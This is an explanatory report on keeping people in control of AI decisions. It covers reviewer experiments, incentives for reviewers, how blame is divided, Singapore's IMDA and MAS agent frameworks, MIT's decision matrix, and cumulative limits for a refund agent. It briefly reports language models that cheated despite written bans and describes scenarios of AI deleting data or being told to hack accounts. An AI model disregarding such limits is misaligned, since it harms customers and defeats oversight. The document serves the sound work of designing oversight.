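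Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found this in a game where group members contribute to a shared target and risk losing what they kept if the group falls short. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) compares this result with the finding that delegation makes people behave worse, and concludes that the effect depends on the conditions. One likely reason is that selfishness can cost the delegator money in the group game, whereas misreporting a die roll only earns them money. The temptation to delegate selfishly also arises with human agents. In an older experiment described in the 2022 paper, people choosing someone to donate on their behalf tended to pick those who would give least.

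### Recruiters with better and worse advice

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua studied people who check a machine's advice. He hired 181 professional recruiters to look at 44 job applications each and decide whether each applicant was good enough at maths for an interview. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus, up to $20.

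He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI tool or one of three tools, and told those with a tool how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice. The table covers the other 32 and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. Its figures combine the average for recruiters without a tool with the paper's estimates of each tool's effect.

| Tool's accuracy | Advice followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
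|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better of the two imperfect tools were "falling asleep at the wheel". He argues that good advice makes checking seem less worthwhile, so a company might get better decisions from a weaker tool that keeps its staff attentive.

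The evidence for this is mixed. The clearest result is that recruiters with the 75% tool spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% tool. But recruiters with the 85% tool took about as long as those with no tool, so the better tool did not make them hurry. They also opened about as many sections of each application as the other recruiters did. The one-point difference in accuracy between the two groups with tools could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). On a ten-point scale that also counted how confident the recruiters were, the difference was just short of statistical significance (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

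Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that a recruiter who accepted all the 85% tool's advice would have judged about 27 of the 32 applications correctly, instead of 24. Even with the nearly perfect tool, recruiters rejected about 15% of the advice, nearly always wrongly. He therefore thinks companies should remove recruiters from simple prediction tasks like this one. He also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, partly because the two groups read different descriptions of their tools. One tool was said to have performed "very well" and the other "well", and this wording may have affected recruiters more than the numbers did.

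Collins's recommendation makes sense when someone has measured the tool's accuracy on cases with known answers, as Dell'Acqua had. Most employers do not know which rejected applicants would have been good at the job, so they cannot easily tell whether their recruiters improve on the tool's decisions or make them worse.

The tools in this study were prediction models that software engineers had built for a 2020 experiment, and they gave one recommendation per applicant. The HBS AI Institute now presents the study as foundational research for the era of AI agents. But a person supervising an agent deals with long sequences of actions, so the study is best read as an early result about simpler systems.

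People can sometimes spend less time checking without checking less well. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can give when the defendant does not respond. An AI assistant that cited the relevant evidence raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time by 24% to 34%. Pointing reviewers to the evidence reduces the time they spend searching for it, while a recommendation without evidence mainly reduces how much they think about the case.

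### Paying reviewers to think for themselves

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that reviewers may accept poor advice for rational reasons. In their model, a reviewer accepts the machine's answer without checking if:

chance the machine is right ≥ chance the reviewer would be right − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

Suppose a reviewer earns 6p for a correct answer, loses nothing for a wrong one, and values the effort of working out the answer at 1p. The last term, her effort divided by the reward, is then 1 ÷ 6, or about 17 percentage points. If she would be right 90% of the time on her own, she will accept any advice that is at least 73% likely to be right. Her employer gets worse decisions even though she understands the odds perfectly.

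They tested whether a bonus could correct this. In their experiment, 180 people sorted distorted photographs with an AI system's advice, in three groups of 60:

- *Ordinary pay*: 6p for each correct answer.
- *Flat bonus*: 3p for each correct answer, plus 3p if the participant chose to work it out without the AI.
- *Targeted bonus*: 3p for each correct answer, plus 6p for working it out, but only where the AI had low confidence.

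Participants on ordinary pay accepted 50.5% of the advice without trying the task themselves. The flat bonus cut this to 13.0% and the targeted bonus to 19.9%. But accuracy hardly changed. It was 64.3% with ordinary pay, 63.2% with the flat bonus and 65.3% with the targeted bonus. Holstein and colleagues report that both differences from ordinary pay are statistically significant after weighting the data. However, the differences are only about a tenth as large as the typical variation between participants, which makes them weak evidence of an effect on accuracy with 60 people per group.

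Some participants also gamed the flat bonus by saying they would solve the image themselves and then entering the AI's answer. Some of the matching answers must have been honest agreement, but a few participants said they had copied the AI's answer for the money.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly rate, based solely on getting at least 80% of their ratings right. The offer did not raise their overall accuracy, with or without AI help. Money can make people reject advice more often, but it does not give them the knowledge to identify wrong advice.

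### Scrutiny, personal stakes and planted errors

Concern about appearances can have a similar effect. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports that participants who had more reason to worry about their image followed an AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often. They did worse as a result, because the AI was right 85% of the time and their own answers were right only about 25% of the time. An employer who simply tells reviewers to show more independence may get the same result. This study and the Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending suggest that a high override rate is not necessarily a sign of good judgement.

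A real stake in the outcome may help more. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it reviewed and no automation bias in four others. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Many of the nine used online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The experts had both a stake and expertise, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The Citigroup trader clicked through 711 warnings despite having both.

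Employers can also make it easier to disagree with a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. A refund clerk who can accept a system's decision with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it faces the same pressure. Her employer can remove that pressure by asking for the same short reason either way.

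Planted errors are useful because the organisation knows the right answer. Anthropic used them to test 1,053 people on permission prompts. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewers on ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake, a weakness that a total score alone would not show. The test did not count false alarms, so it cannot show how much correct material the systems would have rejected.

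Planted errors might also keep people alert. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI reviewers looked up more lines of a draft when the researchers told them to expect more errors. The reviewer caught 32% of faulty drafts with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. People might also check more if they knew that some of their cases were tests, but they could learn to recognise the tests and check the other cases less carefully.

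### Whom people blame

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases, including one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

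Of the 190 people who passed the checks, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. Three of them began with the same division in a case about a leaked manuscript:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant, later | 10% | 55% | 35% | |
| Second participant, later | 12% | 47% | 41% | |
| Third participant, later | 25% | 30% | 45% | |

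The first juror gave the AI's whole share to the company, and the second increased everyone's share in proportion. The third more than doubled the victim's share, although nothing about the victim's behaviour had changed. If the loss were $100,000 and the court deducted the victim's share, the victim would receive $90,000 under the first juror's division and $75,000 under the third's.

In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, at least some of its share moved to the user or the victim. This is the count to use if a company should answer for its AI as it would for an employee. In 26 of 95 judgements, the user's or victim's share rose by more than proportional scaling would explain, which is stronger evidence that people shift blame away from the company. One participant who gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deleted data assigned none to the company, because it "wasn't directly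 involved in the deletion". By that reasoning, managers would be less responsible when they are less involved in individual decisions.

Delegating to a machine may protect people when the outcome is bad. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), participants could do a task that affected someone else's pay or delegate it, and the other person could then adjust the participant's own payment. After a bad outcome, participants who had delegated to a machine received a more favorable adjustment if the machine had caused it than if they had caused it themselves. Of the participants who could delegate to a machine, 56% did so, compared with 46% of those who could delegate to a person, but with about 75 people in each group that difference could be chance.

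People sometimes see an AI's developer as a cause of what the AI does. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants judged stories about an AI. In one story, the developer ignored the results of security tests, and a user then told the AI to hack bank accounts. Participants rated the user as only slightly more of a cause than the developer, and the difference was not statistically significant. In another, the developer skipped the tests and the user told the AI only to obtain money. Participants rated the developer slightly above the AI as a cause, again without a significant difference. Both the instruction and the developer's conduct changed between the stories, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the vaguer instruction.

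In Nguyen and colleagues' cases, a company deploys the system, so the results do not show how jurors would divide fault between the company and the manager who chose the system.

### What to write down, check and reward

Before switching on the software at the refund desk, the manager could write down how she expects it to meet its target. "Cut costs by 10%" would become "cut costs by 10% through fewer breakages and fewer duplicate refunds, with no rise in refusals of valid claims". If she wanted the software to refuse valid claims, she would have to say so, as participants who wrote rules for the die had to. Her name on the document would also make it harder to blame the clerk or the customer later. Where possible, the payment software should enforce the limits, because a written ban did not reliably stop the models in Köbis and colleagues' tests.

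Auditors should focus on the decisions that help the manager reach her target. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 daily decisions are refusals, and these include all 100 wronged customers. A random sample of 300 decisions would include about three of those customers, while 300 randomly chosen refusals would include about 15. The retailer would still need to check a smaller sample of payments to catch overpayments.

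Reviewers' rewards should depend on how they decide test cases with known answers, including correct proposals as well as planted errors. A clerk who rejects everything would catch every planted error, so a bonus for catches alone would repeat the mistake of the flat bonus. If her 140 daily files included seven wrong and seven correct test proposals, her employer would have 70 results after a five-day week. None of the test decisions should reach a customer. The manager's bonus should count wrongful refusals found in the audit against the savings, or the manager will still gain from mistakes that reviewers are paid to find.

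## Schemes for deciding which decisions need a person

The manager at the refund desk capped the software's refunds at £200 and sent larger claims to a clerk. She could as easily have set the cap at £100, or sent the clerk every claim in which the customer disputes the facts. In 2026 a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and two Singaporean public bodies published schemes for making such choices more systematically. The two bodies are the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which is responsible for the digital industries, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator.

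### Sorting decisions by risk and ambiguity

*Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026), the MIT scheme, sorts a company's decisions by risk and ambiguity. *Risk* is how much damage a wrong decision would do and how hard it would be to reverse. *Ambiguity* is how far the data leave the answer open. If a company charges a customer twice, its records show the mistake, so the decision whether to refund her has low ambiguity. The decision is more ambiguous if she claims that a stranger used her card, because reasonable people could read the same records differently.

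| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low ambiguity | *Routine*: AI acts, and a process owner watches for patterns | *Consequential*: AI acts within set limits, and people monitor it and handle exceptions |
| High ambiguity | *Exploratory*: people and AI define the problem together, and people monitor the results | *Strategic*: people lead, and AI gathers information and options |

The briefing takes its examples from One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company that was running more than 50 agents in early 2026. Choosing which customers receive an advertisement is a routine decision there, and upgrading a customer's plan is a consequential one. Agents also suggest ideas for marketing campaigns (exploratory) and ways to manage the network's power use (strategic).

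Sebastian and colleagues also divide each decision into three activities. *Framing* means defining the problem, the constraints and what counts as success. *Acting* covers everything from gathering information to carrying out the choice. *Learning* means watching the outcomes, taking responsibility for them and changing the system. For a consequential decision, people can frame and learn while the AI does most of the acting. For example, One NZ's leaders decided that the company must never get a price wrong for a customer, and used that rule to choose which customer conversations needed a person. Every agent at the company also has a named business owner. The chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciles accounts, and a finance manager in the AI team looked after it day to day.

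In this scheme, high risk alone doesn't justify having a person approve each decision. If the right answer is clear, good limits on the system may work better, as they do in stock trading. Many companies would probably make the mistake of sending every expensive decision to a person.

The definition of risk is weaker, because it includes only "financial, operational, or reputational impact", which are mostly harms to the company. An insurer that saves money by wrongly refusing a claim could class the decision as low risk and automate it. A company using the matrix should score the risk to the customer separately and use the higher of the two scores.

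The matrix is management advice with no legal force. It draws on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. The briefing predicts that companies that divide decisions this way, and do it well, will move faster and reduce risk, but it does not compare their results with other companies' results.

### Two meanings of "checkpoint" in Singapore

Singapore's IMDA launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. Version 1.5 followed on 20 May and added guidance on agents that work in physical spaces such as warehouses, according to Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems*. The framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. In May the member of parliament Sylvia Lim asked what would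 lead the government to turn the framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. In its written reply, the digital ministry described the framework as guidance (MDDI, 2026).

Under IMDA's approach, a company first restricts the agent's powers. It gives each agent an identity so that staff can trace its actions, controls which systems the agent can reach, and considers how an attacker might take the agent over. A person then approves the agent's work at "significant checkpoints", such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Governance Frameworks Offer a Roadmap for Managing Risks* (2026), a law firm's note on the January version, lists deleting data, sending communications and making payments as examples.

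IMDA recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works, whereas the EU's AI Act requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. IMDA also wants companies to define who is responsible for what, both among their own staff and between themselves and outside vendors, because several parties may be involved with an agent and each can assume that another is watching it.

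MAS uses the word "checkpoint" differently in SAFR (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime), a framework it published on 3 July 2026 with banks and financial technology companies. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains the reasoning: agents increasingly act too fast for people to intervene. A SAFR checkpoint is therefore software that sits between every decision an agent makes and its execution. Each action passes through these steps:

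1. The agent declares what it intends to do.
2. The checkpoint verifies that the institution has authorised this agent to do it.
3. It compares the action with the institution's policies and risk limits.
4. It records the result.
5. It allows the action, blocks it, or passes it to a person.

The record is meant to help staff review the decision later and correct it if the outcome was not what the institution intended. Claude Code's auto mode works similarly but lets the agent edit project files without a check. A SAFR checkpoint would also check those edits, but it would stop harmful ones only if the institution had written a rule that identified them.

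MAS's chairman, Gan Kim Yong, has presented SAFR as a potential approach, according to Fintech News Singapore. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it does not indicate what MAS may require in future.

MAS's Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management carry more weight. They set out what the regulator expects of every financial institution, for all types of AI. Breaching MAS guidelines is not in itself an offence, but MAS can take a breach into account when it assesses how well a bank manages its risks. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* reports that MAS issued the guidelines on 7 October 2026. The expectations for boards and for risk assessment apply from 7 October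 2027, and the rest from 7 October 2028. Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* places human oversight in the later group.

Each institution must keep an inventory of its AI systems that lists their approved uses and the people accountable for them. It must assess how autonomous each system is and how much harm it could do by performing poorly, then choose controls to match. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that a basic policy is enough for proofreading emails, while credit decisions need much stricter controls. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need more guidance.

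### One refund agent under all three schemes

Suppose a payment company in Singapore buys an agent from a vendor to deal with its customers. The agent answers questions, refunds up to $50, handles claims of up to $5,000, and closes accounts. MAS's guidelines would cover this company, but not an ordinary shop using the same agent.

| Action | MIT's matrix | IMDA's framework | MAS's SAFR |
|---|---|---|---|
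| Answer a question about fees | Routine, or consequential if a wrong price is unacceptable; the agent answers | A person approves only if the company treats the message as a significant checkpoint | Software checks and records the answer, then allows it |
| Refund a $50 double charge | Routine; the agent pays | Unclear, because this is a payment but a small one | Software allows it if it is within the agent's limits |
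| Refund $5,000 | Consequential if the records settle the claim, strategic if they do not | A person approves | Software passes it to a person if the company's rules say so |
| Close an account | Depends on who wants it closed and why | A person approves if nobody could easily undo it | Software passes it to a person if the company's rules say so |

The schemes differ most clearly on a $5,000 double charge. Under MIT's matrix, the company could let the agent refund the customer, since the records show what happened. IMDA's framework suggests human approval, because a $5,000 payment is a high-stakes action. IMDA's answer seems better, provided the clerk can check something the agent did not, such as whether the customer has already received the money through her bank. A clerk who sees only the same two entries as the agent adds little. A company that took the law firm's examples literally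 would have a person approve every payment and message, and would lose most of the benefit of having an agent.

No category in MIT's matrix suits a customer's claim that a stranger spent $5,000 on her card. The claim is ambiguous and the stakes are high, so the matrix classes it as "strategic" and assigns it to executive sponsors. They should set the policy on disputed payments, but a trained clerk should decide her case.

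Singapore's schemes leave most of the details to the company. One workable arrangement, with invented figures, would be:

| Action | Who decides | Fixed limits | What staff check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Agent | Quotes fees only from the current price list | 50 answers a day |
| Refunds up to $50 | Agent | Original card only; $150 per customer in 30 days; $15,000 a day in total | 100 payments and 200 refusals a day |
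| Larger refunds, up to $5,000 | A clerk, who studies the evidence before seeing the agent's proposal | The payment service rejects any refund without the clerk's approval | One in five, by a second clerk who cannot see the first decision |
| Closure at the customer's request | Agent, after seven days' notice | No closure while a claim is open | 20 closures a week |
| Closure for suspected fraud | A clerk, after hearing from the customer | The agent has no permission to do this | Every closure the customer contests |

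The head of customer service owns the agent and is accountable for its wrongful refusals as well as the money it saves. The vendor must announce every update in advance.

The company also has to decide what would suspend the agent. Under MAS's guidelines, an institution should consider limiting, suspending or replacing a third party's AI service if it cannot reduce the risk to a level it accepts. But the duty engineer needs a more specific rule, such as "suspend the agent if it pays the wrong card, if the records stop, or if seven or more of the day's 300 sampled refund decisions are wrong". If 1% of these decisions are normally wrong, the sample will contain three mistakes on average, and seven or more on about one day in 30. If the error rate rises to 3%, the rule has about an 80% chance of stopping the agent after the first day's sample. If a false alarm every month is too disruptive,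 the company could check a second sample before suspending the agent. Requests should go to clerks while the agent is suspended.

### What human oversight costs

Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, reports in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that the consulting firm McKinsey examined the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. Human oversight made up 70 to 75% of these costs, and charges for using the AI model made up 20 to 25%. Pan does not explain how McKinsey defined oversight or measured its cost, and he warns that the shares will differ between tasks, so these figures are best treated as a single example.

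A high share of spending on oversight also doesn't mean that a company is spending too much on it. Suppose each conversation costs $1, with 72 cents for oversight, 23 cents for the model and 5 cents for everything else. If the price of the model halves, the total falls to 88.5 cents and oversight's share rises to 81%, although the oversight hasn't changed. The share is more useful for showing where a company could save money. Halving the spending on oversight would save 36 cents, about three times as much as halving the price of the model, so companies will be under pressure to cut oversight.

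To decide which reviews are worth paying for, a company can compare the cost of a review with the loss it prevents. Suppose a clerk costs $36 an hour and spends three minutes on each refund, so that a review costs $1.80. If the agent wrongly pays 1% of refunds and the clerk catches half of these mistakes, the review pays for itself when:

refund × 0.01 × 0.5 > $1.80

refund > $360

Reviewing a $5,000 refund prevents an average loss of $25, so it is worthwhile even if it takes 15 minutes and costs $9. Reviewing a $50 refund prevents an average loss of 25 cents.

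The break-even point depends heavily on what share of mistakes the reviewer catches. If clerks caught only 13.6%, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment, it would rise to about $1,300. The calculation also leaves out wrongful refusals, which cost the customer, not the company. The company can include them by counting a customer's loss as its own, but a three-minute review of a $50 claim would still cost more than it saved. Sampling and an easy way to complain are better protection for customers with small claims.

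### Small permitted actions that add up

The calculation that favors raising the agent's limit from $50 to $360 assumes that each refund is independent of the others. A dishonest customer could split a false $5,000 claim into 100 claims of $50, each within the agent's limit. A faulty update could pay $50 each to 2,000 people who are owed nothing. That would cost $100,000, which is 20 times as much as a single $5,000 refund that needs a clerk's approval.

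MIT's matrix can deal with this if the company classifies the rule rather than each refund. Sebastian and colleagues describe consequential decisions as well-defined ones with a broad impact on "many people" or "significant resources". Paying one customer $50 is routine, but letting an agent pay $50 to anyone who meets certain conditions is consequential. Cigna's managers made this kind of decision when they added the nerve test to their list, and so did the Australian ministers who approved Robodebt, where each debt was tiny by a government's standards.

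A *cumulative limit* caps the total of many actions. If the company normally pays about $10,000 a day in small refunds, a daily limit of $15,000 would stop the faulty update after at most 300 payments of $50. The monthly limit of $150 per customer would hold the dishonest customer to three refunds, but he could get around it by opening 20 accounts and collecting $3,000. The limit would work better if the company also counted refunds by payment card and delivery address. If a genuine fault affects thousands of people in one day, the agent will reach its daily limit by lunchtime, and the company should then send the remaining claims to clerks instead of refusing them.

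Stock trading provides the best evidence for cumulative limits. Knight Capital would have lost less with an automatic cap on its total position, and the block on whole baskets used in New York would have stopped Citigroup's mistaken sale in London. This evidence comes from accidents rather than trials comparing firms with and without the limits, but in both cases it is clear how a limit would have worked.

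Limits on money do not catch every harm that accumulates. A thousand wrongful refusals cost the company nothing, so the company also needs an alarm on the share of claims refused. Actions that are each permitted can also cause harm in combination. If the agent refuses a customer's claim on Monday and closes her account at her request on Friday, she could lose access to the records she needs to challenge the refusal. This is why the arrangement above bars closures while a claim is open, though it would also have to keep a refused claim open long enough for her to contest it.

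In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) recommend following a single action from the permission behind it to the customer's chance to contest it. For a $5,000 refund, the company would ask who authorised the agent, whether the clerk's approval comes before the payment, who checks the result independently, and how the company could recover a mistaken payment. This approach exposes gaps between controls that look adequate separately. It could still miss a customer who makes 100 small claims, because each claim would pass, so a company also needs cumulative limits.

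### Limits that go out of date

The $360 threshold was right only for an agent that wrongly pays 1% of refunds. If the vendor updates the model and the rate rises to 3%, clerks should review all refunds above $120. If it falls to 0.2%, they can review only those above $1,800. The company may not revisit its threshold for a year, even though a vendor can change the error rate overnight.

In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) object that the rules banks use to control model risk assume a fixed algorithm that the bank can validate once. Pan makes a similar point about permissions. When he asked a senior banker whether the bank could instantly adjust an agent's powers to suit new circumstances, the banker called it a difficult question that needed more analysis. Even simple limits become outdated, like the price threshold that Citigroup loosened in 2020 and did not review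 before its accident.

Companies can schedule reviews of an automated system's limits. MAS expects institutions to review their controls regularly, and IMDA recommends regular reviews of human oversight. For the refund agent, the company could review every limit each quarter and after any model update, price change or suspension.

A stronger version lets permissions expire. Open Security Architecture, a library of security designs, recommends that an agent's access credentials cover only specific operations and stop working when its session ends. This limits what a thief can do with a stolen credential. A company could apply the same idea to management decisions by ending the agent's authority to pay refunds every 90 days unless its owner renews it. If the owner did nothing, the agent could no longer pay refunds, whereas the looser threshold at Citigroup stayed in place when nobody acted.

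Renewal could also become a nominal approval. If a company with 50 agents gave each of them ten permissions that expired every quarter, its managers would face 2,000 renewals a year, or eight every working day. They would probably soon approve them without checking. Even a yearly sign-off can become a formality, as Knight's certificate did. It would be better to put expiry dates on only a few powerful permissions and have the owner look at the latest sample before renewing them.

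The case for scheduled reviews and expiring permissions is weaker than the case for cumulative limits. The Citigroup example shows what can happen when nobody revisits a limit, but not how often a scheduled review would catch the problem. Short-lived credentials are an established security measure, but their use doesn't show that managers think harder when a permission is about to expire. A company could test this by deliberately including an outdated limit among the renewals and seeing whether anyone notices.

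### What companies say and what they do

MIT's interviews are a useful account of how executives want to divide decisions, but they cover only nine companies, too few to show what most companies do. The briefing also omits the wording of the questions, and One NZ approved some of the material about itself. One NZ reports that agents resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in its app, which shows that it has delegated this work. The briefing does not report how many of the answers were right or how often staff overruled an agent.

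Published documents reveal even less about human control. Shi and DiFranzo examined 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks, to see which parts of an agent's oversight these documents made clear.

| What the source made clear | Sources, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| How the agent gets access to tools | 40 |
| How the system records its actions | 37 |
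| Where a person or rule can stop it | 6 |
| Whether an independent party checks the result | 4 |
| How to repair a mistake | 2 |
| How an affected person can challenge an action | 1 |

Shi and DiFranzo chose technically detailed sources, so typical documents may be less informative. But most of the 63 are research papers, whose authors have little reason to describe a complaints procedure. The audit covers only what is public, and companies may have controls they do not publish.

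Records of what staff did are more revealing than a company's statement that it has human oversight. The software company that doubled its output had a review process throughout, but colleagues reviewed a shrinking share of the changes. Citigroup's traders changed a limit hundreds of times without the approval that the bank's policy required. Yet both companies could have truthfully told a survey that they had human oversight. A better survey would ask how many decisions each reviewer handled last month, how many they rejected, and when someone last changed a limit.
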